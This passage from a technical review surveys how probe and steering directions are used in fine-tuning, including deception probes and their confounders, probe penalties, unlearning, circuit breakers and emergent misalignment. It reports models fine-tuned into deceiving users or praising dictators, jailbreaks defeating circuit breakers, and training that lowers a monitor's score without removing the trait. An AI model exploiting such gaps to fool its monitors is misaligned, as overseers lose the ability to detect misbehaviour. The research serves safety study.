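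Other confounders work the same way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers training data in which the model's output always matches the correct answer, so the data don't determine which of the two a probe reads. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) looks at vectors built from a model's successes and failures on a classification task. If most failures occur on one label, the vector mainly captures a preference for a label. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, found that deception probes often fire on sarcasm and on deceptive lines the model was only asked to recite or translate.

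A probe can be highly accurate even if its direction also measures other things. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show this with an image classifier. For each concept, such as "horse", they trained a probe, collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to detect those images. The second probe's training data contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes still detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The mean cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62.

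### What training will change

The flattery example left out the cost of each change. To include it, let

w = 0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂

where f₁ is deception, f₂ is a formal style, and the two are unit vectors at right angles. Style is in the direction only because of confounding. A reply has both features at strength 2, so its score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. Training has to bring the score down to 1.0.

Changing a feature usually has a cost, because it makes the rest of the training objective worse. Suppose deception helps the model to complete its task, while style hardly matters. If training lowers deception by x and style by y, let the cost be 9x² + y². The cheapest solution minimises this cost subject to

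0.8x + 0.6y = 1.8

At the minimum, each reduction is proportional to the feature's weight in w divided by its penalty, so x : y = 0.8/9 : 0.6/1. This gives x ≈ 0.37 and y ≈ 2.5. With equal penalties, x would be 1.44 and y would be 1.08.

| | Deception | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| After training, equal costs | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| After training, deception nine times as costly | 1.63 | −0.51 | 1.0 |

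The last two replies have the same score, but one is still mostly deceptive. Its style has gone past neutral to informal. If style could not fall below zero, training would have to lower deception somewhat more, by 0.75, which would still leave it at 1.25.

Steering makes the same change as training does when deception and style are equally hard to change, since subtracting 1.8w from the activation lowers deception by 1.44 and style by 1.08. The same direction can therefore work well for steering and badly as a training target.

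Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in people. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) models people who can respond to an assessment by improving or by gaming it, and examines when the assessor can encourage improvement. The ways people respond depend on how costs grow with effort, as well as on how large they are. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) proves that people put all their effort into one feature when costs are proportional to effort, but spread it out when costs are squared or follow a similar curve. In the deception example, proportional costs of 9 and 1 per unit would put the whole change into style and leave deception at 2.

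A probe's accuracy on fixed data shows how well the whole sum predicts the concept, but not which term an optimiser will move. That also depends on how easy each term is to change, which the test data don't measure. If formal style accompanied deception in every example, the score along w would separate deceptive from honest replies perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, regardless of how easy either was to change. Optimisers have exploited such correlates in experiments described later.

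### Better examples

One remedy is to use pairs of examples that differ only in the concept. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) did this in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* for three reasons a model might decline to answer: the question is ambiguous, beyond the model's knowledge, or harmful. The questions in each pair share a template. For example, "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes ambiguous without the year. They computed each direction from 64 such pairs and compared it with one computed from separately collected datasets, which most earlier work used. In Qwen3-4B, the directions from matched pairs had larger steering effects for all three reasons, both when added and when subtracted.

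The comparison somewhat favours the matched pairs, because the test questions came from the same templates as those pairs. The two questions in each harmful pair also still differ in topic. In one pair, the harmful question is about picking the lock on a front door and the harmless one is about drafting a weekly meal plan. Moreover, a larger steering effect does not show that a direction is purer.

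Matching also does not remove anything that changes together with the concept. The worst lie detector in the table above was built from true and false replies to identical prompts, and it still did not distinguish truth from obedience. Separating the two requires examples where the true answer is not the obedient one. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, which makes the true answer both disobedient and improbable. Their new probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the obedience test and 0.976 on role-play with the same prompt.

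The perfect score is unsurprising because the training data was designed to remove that confounder. The role-play result is better evidence, though answering truthfully there also means disobeying instructions. Results on another model, Gemma 4 31B, suggest that the list of confounders is incomplete. On that model, one of the earlier probes passed all the confounder tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt.

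### Removing unwanted directions

A researcher who knows the confounder can estimate a control direction for it and remove that component from the concept direction, just as steering can remove a component from an activation. In the deception example, removing f₂ leaves 0.8f₁, which no longer responds to style. Xenos and colleagues restored their steering vectors this way, using topic labels. They also developed a method that works without topic labels. It compares examples of the target concept with examples of other concepts, and keeps the part of the vector that lies along directions where the target varies more than the others do. On the skewed data, this method scored 0.543, not far below the 0.583 they achieved with labels.

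*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to estimate control directions. Vectors that steer a model's reasoning may also carry traces of each question's subject or difficulty. The method runs the model on the question text alone, finds the main directions along which its activations vary, and removes those directions from the steering vector. The paper calls this a heuristic because nobody knows whether the unwanted part lies exactly along them.

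Control directions help only with confounders that someone has thought of or that show up in the comparison data. Removing them can also remove part of the concept. If the vectors for style and deception had a cosine of 0.6, removing style from a pure deception vector would shorten it by 20%. This loss is likely to be largest for features that naturally accompany deception, if models give similar vectors to features that occur together.

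### Sparse autoencoders and graded examples

Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition itself. They estimate the whole list of feature vectors at once, without being told which concepts to look for. An encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers s, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

s = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Ds + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings ĥ close to h and keeps s sparse, either by adding a penalty or by keeping only the largest entries. If training works, the columns of D are the feature vectors fᵢ and the entries of s are their strengths aᵢ. A trainer could then penalise the entry for deception and leave the entry for style out of the loss.

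The first difficulty is knowing what an entry stands for. Researchers usually label it by reading the texts that activate it most, and then check the label by steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that a label can fit those texts and still miss some of what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with features labelled as AI self-disclaimers, passages in which a model explains that it is an AI. At some strengths, Qwen3-1.7B switched to a contemplative voice and Gemma-2-2B began to speak as "we".

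Researchers can use graded examples to choose features without relying on labels. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite a neutral answer three times in a row to make it more sycophantic, and three times to make it less so, which gave seven levels. They passed Llama 3.1 8B's activations through an autoencoder with 65,536 features, about 91 of which are active on a typical input. They kept only features whose average strength never fell between successive levels from neutral to one of the extremes. Reply length did not change steadily across the levels, so this test should exclude a feature that only tracks length. A comparison of two groups would have included that feature if the groups differed in average length.

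The filter cannot exclude other properties that rise steadily with sycophancy. Positive sentiment, for example, rose sharply in the more sycophantic rewrites. The three sycophantic levels also barely differed from one another. On a scale from −10 to 10, a judge model gave them average scores of 9.7, 9.9 and 9.5, compared with 6.0 for the neutral answers.

The results favour graded examples, though not uniformly. Bohacek and colleagues trained classifiers to tell sycophantic, neutral and rejecting replies apart and tested them on three new domains:

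| Classifier | Ordinary contrasting examples | Graded examples, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 88.3–93.3% | 98.3–100% |
| Logistic regression | 90.0–96.7% | 95.0–96.7% |

With logistic regression, ordinary contrasting examples did slightly better on one of the three domains and on the original data. In steering, the best version with graded examples lowered a sycophancy score to 0.33, compared with 0.45 for the better of two versions with ordinary contrasting examples. A system prompt also lowered the score to 0.33, and the test had only 50 scenarios.

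### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that both probes and sparse autoencoders have trouble with combinations of features that were missing from their training data. They tested this on artificial activations generated from known features, withholding certain combinations from training. For example, if feature 1 appears in training only with feature 2, a probe for feature 1 may learn to rely on traces of feature 2. It will then fail when the test pairs feature 1 with feature 3 instead.

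With up to 500 features, linear probes were right 83% of the time on the new combinations. A method that knew the true feature vectors and solved for their sparse strengths on each example was right about 97% of the time, so the information was present. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues traced this mainly to the decoder, whose columns pointed in substantially wrong directions. Neither replacing the encoder with a slower, more exact method nor adding training data helped. An older technique for learning feature vectors reached 92%, but it also broke down with many thousands of features.

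This failure has been shown only in artificial data. No public benchmark withholds combinations of natural concepts. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the methods scored almost the same: 95.6% for linear probes, 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder and 95.8% for the older technique.

Training on a score is still likely to produce new combinations of features. In the deception example, the direction came from texts in which deception and formal style occurred together. The easiest way to lower the score was to write deceptive replies in an informal style, a combination those texts did not contain. A probe's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how it will score the replies that training produces.

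## Loss terms computed from a direction

As described earlier, Wehner and Fritz add a toxicity probe's output to the fine-tuning loss:

L = L_LM + λ · p_probe(h)

The gradient of this loss shows what the penalty teaches a model, and how a model can satisfy it without writing anything different.

### From the probe to the weights

The probe computes p = σ(w·h + b). Its derivative with respect to the activation is

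∂p/∂h = p(1 − p) w

so the text affects only the strength of the push along −w. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the probe is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure of toxicity. The most clearly toxic texts therefore get one of the weakest pushes.

To see what the push does to the weights, take a matrix W, at or below the probe's layer, that multiplies a vector a of inner activations and adds Wa to the residual stream. If we count only this immediate effect, the penalty's part of a training step with learning rate η changes W by

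ΔW = −ηλ p(1 − p) w aᵀ

For another text, with inner activations a′, the update changes the matrix's output by −ηλ p(1 − p)(a·a′) w. The output therefore moves along −w for any text whose inner activations overlap with a, whether or not the text is toxic. If the inner activations of all texts share a large common component, their outputs all move by about the same amount.

Lowering every text's score by the same amount reduces the penalty but removes no information. Suppose w·h + b is 2 for a toxic text and −2 for a harmless one, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Subtracting 3 from both scores gives −1 and −5, with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.01. The average penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.14, but the toxic text still scores 4 higher than the harmless one. The AUC is therefore unchanged, and a lower threshold separates the texts as well as before.

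Whether the model's writing changes depends on the layers above the probe. These layers get no gradient from the penalty and learn only from L_LM, which trains them to predict the training text. If they don't use the component along w, the shift doesn't change what the model writes. If they do use it, they can learn to correct for a consistent shift.

Another problem with supervised fine-tuning is that the model computes these activations while reading fixed training text. It can therefore lower the penalty only by representing the same toxic text as less toxic, not by writing something milder. This change may not carry over to what the model writes later.

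### A toxicity penalty in practice

Wehner and Fritz tested the penalty on a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the chat version rarely writes anything toxic. They prompted the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of about 2 million public comments. For each probe, they used 500 responses, averaged the activations over each one, and labelled it as toxic or not with a separate text classifier. They used layer 20, where probes had the highest AUC on validation data.

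They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments, with and without the penalty, and measured how often it gave toxic responses to 100 new comments. They also checked the finished models with the probes used in the penalty, probes not used in training, and probes retrained on the finished model.

| Fine-tuning | Toxicity rate | AUC, penalty probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
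|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | – | – | – |
| Plain | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Penalty from one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Penalty from ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty prevented at most a small part of the rise in toxicity. The difference between 0.38 and 0.35 is three responses out of 100, from a single random seed, so it could easily be due to chance. Strengthening the penalty did not clearly help. In a separate test with ten probes, the rate was 0.40 with plain fine-tuning and between 0.32 and 0.42 with penalties using λ from 1 to 1,000, with no steady trend. The lowest rates came from using the probes one at a time in rotation.

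The penalty also hardly affected how well the model learned to predict toxic comments. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 33.4 with one probe and 33.3 with none. The probes' AUCs barely fell. Wehner and Fritz believe training lowered the scores but kept their order, which is the uniform shift described above.

The type of probe may have contributed to the weak result. *Representation Engineering* (2023) compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression classified best, but strengthening or suppressing its direction had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. Wehner and Fritz's probes also use logistic regression, so their penalty may act on a component that later layers mostly do not use.

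### Letting the probe choose between responses

The probe did better when Wehner and Fritz used it only to choose DPO pairs from the original model's responses to 10,000 prompts. The probe only scores finished responses, as in reinforcement learning, so no gradient passes through it. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to choose pairs.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxicity rate | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
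|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.23 | – | – |
| Text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes lowered toxicity by more than a third. The text classifier did slightly better, but it had an advantage because the same classifier measured the final toxicity rate. Wehner and Fritz did not expect probes to outperform the classifier in this experiment, since toxicity is easy to detect in text. They see the experiment as a proof of concept for traits such as deception, which may not show in the text.

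Surprisingly, toxicity stayed easier to detect after training with probes than after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, and that when a probe has chosen them, this encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. They did not test this explanation. Both versions train only on pairs of texts, so the probe can affect the model only through the texts it selects. The AUCs also come from one seed and from models that rarely write anything toxic. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether the trained model had stopped representing toxic content or still represented it while writing harmless responses.

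The two experiments don't show that selecting responses is better in general than differentiating through a probe. In the penalty experiment, the model also had to learn to predict toxic comments, which worked against the penalty, whereas nothing in the preference experiment encouraged toxicity.

### Giving activations a target

A probe penalty specifies only which way one number should go. Other losses specify where the whole activation should be. *Representation Engineering* calls its version low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA. For each training example, a frozen copy of the model reads the text once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer". The difference between the two activations is a contrast vector v, specific to that example. The loss is

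L = ‖h_θ − (h₀ + αv + βr)‖

where h_θ is the activation of the model in training, h₀ is the frozen model's activation without either instruction, and r is an optional fixed concept direction. The loss covers several layers and all the tokens of the response. It trains the weights to produce the activations that steering would have produced.

The training texts came from a general instruction dataset, and the test was multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA:

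| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Steering with one fixed direction | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Steering with a new contrast vector for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

LoRRA outperformed steering with a fixed direction and achieved roughly two-thirds of the gain from contrast vectors, which need more than three times as much computation whenever the model runs. In text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, using LoRRA to train the 7B model away from immorality and power-seeking lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward hardly changed.

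Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, compared a similar loss with ordinary fine-tuning. Training lowered

L = 0.5 × (1 − cos(h, d))/2

at layers 11 to 17 of Llama-2-13b-chat, where d is an honesty direction. Ackerman added a lightly weighted loss on the output tokens to keep the text from degenerating. The ordinary fine-tuning used only a token loss, which rewarded correct answers to true-or-false questions.

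The two models behaved differently on 21 prompts that gave them a reason to lie. In one, a travel agent on commission must answer a customer's question about complaints against a resort. Two judge models rated the honesty-tuned model more honest than the original on 71% and 76% of the prompts, and less honest on 19% and 10%. They rated the model with ordinary fine-tuning more honest than the original on 33% and 38%, and less honest on 24% and 14%. The honesty-tuned model also did somewhat better than steering, but with so few prompts the difference was not statistically significant.

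This is some of the best evidence that a direction can teach more than example answers can, but the comparison was not quite even. Ackerman computed the direction from true answers paired with an instruction to be honest and false answers paired with an instruction to be dishonest. The ordinary fine-tuning used the answers without the instructions, so it had less information about what honesty means. Von Klinski and colleagues' lie-detector tests showed that directions built from such instructions can also track obedience. Ackerman warns that the method depends on the quality of its vector, and noticed that the tuned models seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

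Later work has kept the basic idea. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy, used LoRRA as one of two baseline methods for making models more honest. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) trains on the difference between prompts identical except for one word about honesty. It also constrains coherence, because a loss on activations alone can have degenerate solutions.

### Scrambling harmful knowledge

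A target can also be deliberately meaningless. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted models to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses two sets of texts, one to forget and one to retain:

L = ‖h_θ(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h_θ(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here u is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training, and c is a large number. Training makes the activations on hazardous texts large and aligns them with u, which carries no useful information for the later layers, while keeping the activations on harmless texts close to those of the original model. Since u is not a concept direction, the loss is selective only through the choice of texts in each set.

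Li and colleagues tested the result with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing gives 25%. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

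The models lost little accuracy on MMLU overall but much more in the neighbouring subjects of introductory virology and computer security. Linear probes trained on the activations recovered the hazardous answers only slightly better than chance. Even so, Li and colleagues caution that RMU changes only three layers and may hide knowledge more than remove it.

Later analyses support that caution. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* argues for the claim in its title. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the weakness to the loss itself. The gradient of the forget term is proportional to h − c·u, so much of it lies along the directions in which activations already vary most. Changes along those directions are easy to reverse. To fix this, the paper removes them from h before computing the loss.

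*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* explains that RMU makes answers wrong or nonsensical because it lowers the model's confidence in its next token. In the paper's experiments, the forget loss failed to converge when the activations were longer than c, which made RMU less effective in middle and late layers.

Other researchers have replaced parts of RMU. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing all features alike, and instead weights each feature by its importance to the hazardous text. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) made two models forget more than RMU did and preserved slightly more of their general knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that misdirecting activations can also produce controllable side behaviours and capabilities, so the choice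 of target vector can affect more than forgetting.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aimed to stop harmful output of any kind. When they tried the RMU loss for this purpose, it failed to converge. Their own loss has no common target. It moves each harmful text's activation away from where the original model had it:

L = c_s · ReLU(cos(h_θ, h₀)) on harmful texts + c_r · ‖h_θ − h₀‖ on harmless texts

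The ReLU sets the harmful part of the loss to zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. During training, the weight c_s falls and c_r rises.

Across ten test conditions, most of them attacks that training had not covered, the average rate of harmful compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. However, Llama's refusal rate on ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Protection against a kind of harm depended on how closely the training examples resembled it.

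Much of this benefit was available without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained a linear probe on the same data and stopped any response that it flagged, with a threshold that gave about as many false alarms as the circuit breakers. On five of the test conditions, they measured these rates of harmful compliance:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 80.6% | 32.6% |
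| Linear probe as a monitor | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The attacks did not target the probe, so this test may overstate how well the monitor works. But a trainer who already has a good probe should compare any new loss with simply using the probe as a monitor.

Earlier tests made circuit breakers look more robust than they were. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that stronger tests defeated the defence every time in one setting, although that setting gives the attacker unusual access to the model. The loss allows such failures because being at right angles to one vector rules out very little in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the harmful content could remain readable along other directions.

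### Holding a score in place

Losses can also use a direction to stop fine-tuning from changing something that already works. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, wanted models to keep refusing harmful requests while they learned new tasks. They suspected that safety declines partly because the refusal direction moves during ordinary fine-tuning. Their loss keeps each token's score along the original direction r close to its starting value:

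L = L_LM + α Σ |r·h_θ − r·h₀|

The sum covers every token of the training response at every layer, and each layer has its own r. A light constraint (α of 0.1 or 0.2) can be applied throughout training. A strong one (α of 1 or 2) improves safety further but makes the model learn the task less well, so Du and colleagues applied it only during the early epochs, when the direction moves fastest.

They fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and general dialogue, none of it intended to be harmful. The table shows the average success rate across six kinds of harmful request or jailbreak.

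| Fine-tuning | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| Ordinary | 61% | 71% | 69% |
| Light constraint throughout | 29% | 63% | 36% |
| Strong constraint early | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Strong constraint early, with 1,000 safety examples | 13% | 9% | 18% |

In the last version, accuracy on the reasoning task was within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. Without the constraint, the safety examples lowered the rate for LLaMA2 only to 35%, so they were not responsible for the whole improvement. Du and colleagues suggest that the safety examples help because nearly all ordinary training texts lie on the harmless side of the refusal direction, so the constraint has little to act on from the other side.

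The constraint still worked when the training data included 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The success rate for LLaMA2 was 67% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15% with the early constraint and safety examples.

These results show that the loss protects refusal, but not that the protection comes from using the refusal direction. Any penalty on change might preserve some of the model's original behaviour. Du and colleagues varied the strength, timing and layers of the constraint, but did not compare it with the same constraint along a random direction. They did find that the constraint reduced how much the refusal direction moved, and that constraining only the last layer protected the models less.

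Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested more carefully whether their directions influenced behaviour. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong financial advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Using a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for features that changed during such fine-tuning. They kept a feature only if steering with it made the original model misaligned and steering against it repaired the misaligned one. For each feature that promotes misalignment, they added the penalty

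ReLU(z_θ − z₀)²

where z_θ and z₀ are the feature's strengths in the model being trained and in the frozen original. The penalty is zero unless training makes the feature stronger than it was. For features that protect against misalignment, the signs are reversed.

Across six kinds of bad advice or insecure code, the penalty reduced misalignment on unrelated prompts by an average of 93%, even though the features came only from financial advice. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but performed about 4% worse on it in relative terms, and the share of incoherent responses rose by 2.7 percentage points.

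This is a far larger effect than Wehner and Fritz obtained, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Using a frozen model as the reference may be part of the reason. A toxicity penalty trains the model to give toxic text a low toxicity score, and so to misrepresent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty allows a feature to be as strong as it was in the original model on the same text, so the model can still recognise bad advice. Du and colleagues' constraint has the same property. In both cases the penalty starts at zero, and training has to find a way around it only if the new task pushes activations along the direction.

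When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the fine-tuning for much longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty. Their tests suggest that it came back through other features or layers. Changing the penalty only partly restored its effect.

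## Adding or removing a direction while the model is fine-tuned

A penalty on a feature conflicts with the training data whenever fitting the data would strengthen that feature, and in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longest runs the data's effect outweighed the penalty's. Two other methods alter the activations during fine-tuning only, instead of using a penalty. Preventative steering adds an unwanted direction, while concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes it.

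### Emergent misalignment

The main test case for both methods is emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this misbehaviour disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and what the examples imply about their author seems to matter too.

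Measured rates of misaligned answers vary a lot. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare.

A model can fit the insecure-code dataset either by learning to write insecure code or by becoming the sort of assistant that would deceive its users. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, call these narrow and broad learning. The narrow solution seems easy to reach. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved models every five steps during a 40-step run and found that, on average, models learned 93% of the coding task before emergent misalignment appeared. Stopping early is therefore a low-effort alternative to altering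 activations, although the paper acknowledges that CAFT, which requires interpretability work on each model, achieves a better trade-off.

### What happens in a training step

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering and an automated way to find the vectors. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented it. In this version, GPT-4.1 writes five pairs of opposed system prompts and 50 questions likely to bring out the trait, and the model answers every question ten times under each prompt. A judge model keeps the pairs of answers in which only one shows the trait and both make sense. The persona vector v is the mean difference in activations between the answers with the trait and those without it, averaged over the five prompt pairs.

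On each forward pass, the trainer adds a multiple of this vector at a chosen layer:

h̃ = h + αv

The later layers compute their predictions from h̃, and the loss L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. On the backward pass αv is a constant, so

∂L/∂h = ∂L/∂h̃

Adding v does not change how the gradient passes backward through the addition, but the gradient is now computed at the shifted activations, where the model may have less of the shift along v left to learn.

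CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts by looking for unwanted directions. The trainer compares activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run and extracts the main components of the difference, or uses sparse-autoencoder features. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate each component most and picks out those that represent the unwanted concept. With these directions as the orthonormal columns of a matrix Q, the forward pass computes

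h̃ = h − QQᵀh

and the backward pass gives

∂L/∂h = (I − QQᵀ) ∂L/∂h̃

Neither the next layer's input nor the gradient that reaches earlier layers has a component along the removed directions. Later blocks can still write that component back into the residual stream. Casademunt and colleagues ablated the directions at three layers spread through the network.

A toy calculation shows that these alterations can have very different effects. Suppose the model fits the training data best when the later layers receive a score of 3 along v, so that L = ½(score received − 3)². The weights alone produce a score s, which starts at 0.

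| Alteration during training | Score the later layers read | Score in the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| None | s | 3 |
| Add 3 | s + 3 | 0 |
| Add 5 | s + 5 | −2 |
| Subtract 3 | s − 3 | 6 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0 |

Adding the right amount of the vector leaves the weights unchanged. Adding too much shifts them in the opposite direction from ordinary fine-tuning, and subtracting the vector to suppress a trait doubles the original shift. Removing the direction keeps the loss at 4.5 however the weights change along v, so a real model would have to fit the data through other directions. This is the goal if those directions represent the narrow task, but they might also represent the trait.

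Some evidence supports the two surprising rows. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning, broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. They ran only one seed per condition. Overshooting would explain why sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero when Chen and Arditi used preventative steering on harmless data that taught neither.

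Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, extend the idea to preference training. If the reward is a sum of terms for separate concepts, the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + constant

where cᵢ measures how strongly the response y shows concept i, and the constant depends only on the prompt x. Suppose one concept is unwanted and the added vector raises log π₀ by exactly that concept's term. The term is then "explained away", and the weights have nothing to gain by learning it. This works cleanly only when the concepts are statistically independent. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress a single formatting habit, such as bold text, other habits such as emojis and tables usually declined with it.

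### How well preventative steering works

Chen and Arditi compared preventative steering with steering after training by teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, a task where learning is easy to check. Training on new facts can make a model more likely to invent answers, because it has little basis for distinguishing new facts from invented ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%, but also raised hallucination. They then applied each method just strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level. Accuracy was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training. Preventative steering also preserved the model's MMLU score, while steering after training lowered it substantially.

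This is a clear advantage over steering a finished model, but MMLU measures only general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method also changes how models respond to harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination or sycophancy, which raised the trait score to 89–100%, and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table gives the results for hallucination.

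| Model | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Harmful compliance on HarmBench, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. In most of these runs it probably offset a loss of refusal caused by the training data, since Llama's compliance was 61% after training on the hallucination data but 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects that differed between tests. At strength 3, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark, up from 42%, while its compliance on HarmBench stayed at 48%. MMLU never varied by more than 2.1 points within a series of runs, so checking MMLU alone would not have revealed these changes.

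Tang and colleagues' results on the trait itself are also much weaker than Chen and Arditi's. They steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may explain much of the gap, though the training data also differed. Each of Tang and colleagues' figures comes from a single run.

Riché and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using nine setups and five model families. In each setup, the training data display one trait the model should learn and another it should not. For example, one dataset gives dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model should learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Testing for both traits reveals when a method prevents emergent misalignment simply by stopping the model from learning.

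On average, preventative steering was among the best existing methods, level with inoculation prompting, which trains the model with an instruction to show the unwanted trait and removes the instruction afterwards. CAFT retained less of the desired trait relative to how much it suppressed the unwanted one. However, the confidence intervals are wide, and the comparison somewhat favoured preventative steering, because in the four emergent misalignment setups Riché and colleagues reported the best of three steering vectors but used only one set of directions for CAFT, found by a modified procedure.

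Their own method does better on average than either. It replaces the vector with an inoculation adapter, a small LoRA module trained to produce the unwanted trait. The adapter stays frozen in the model during fine-tuning and is discarded afterwards. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so merely disturbing the model during training is not enough.

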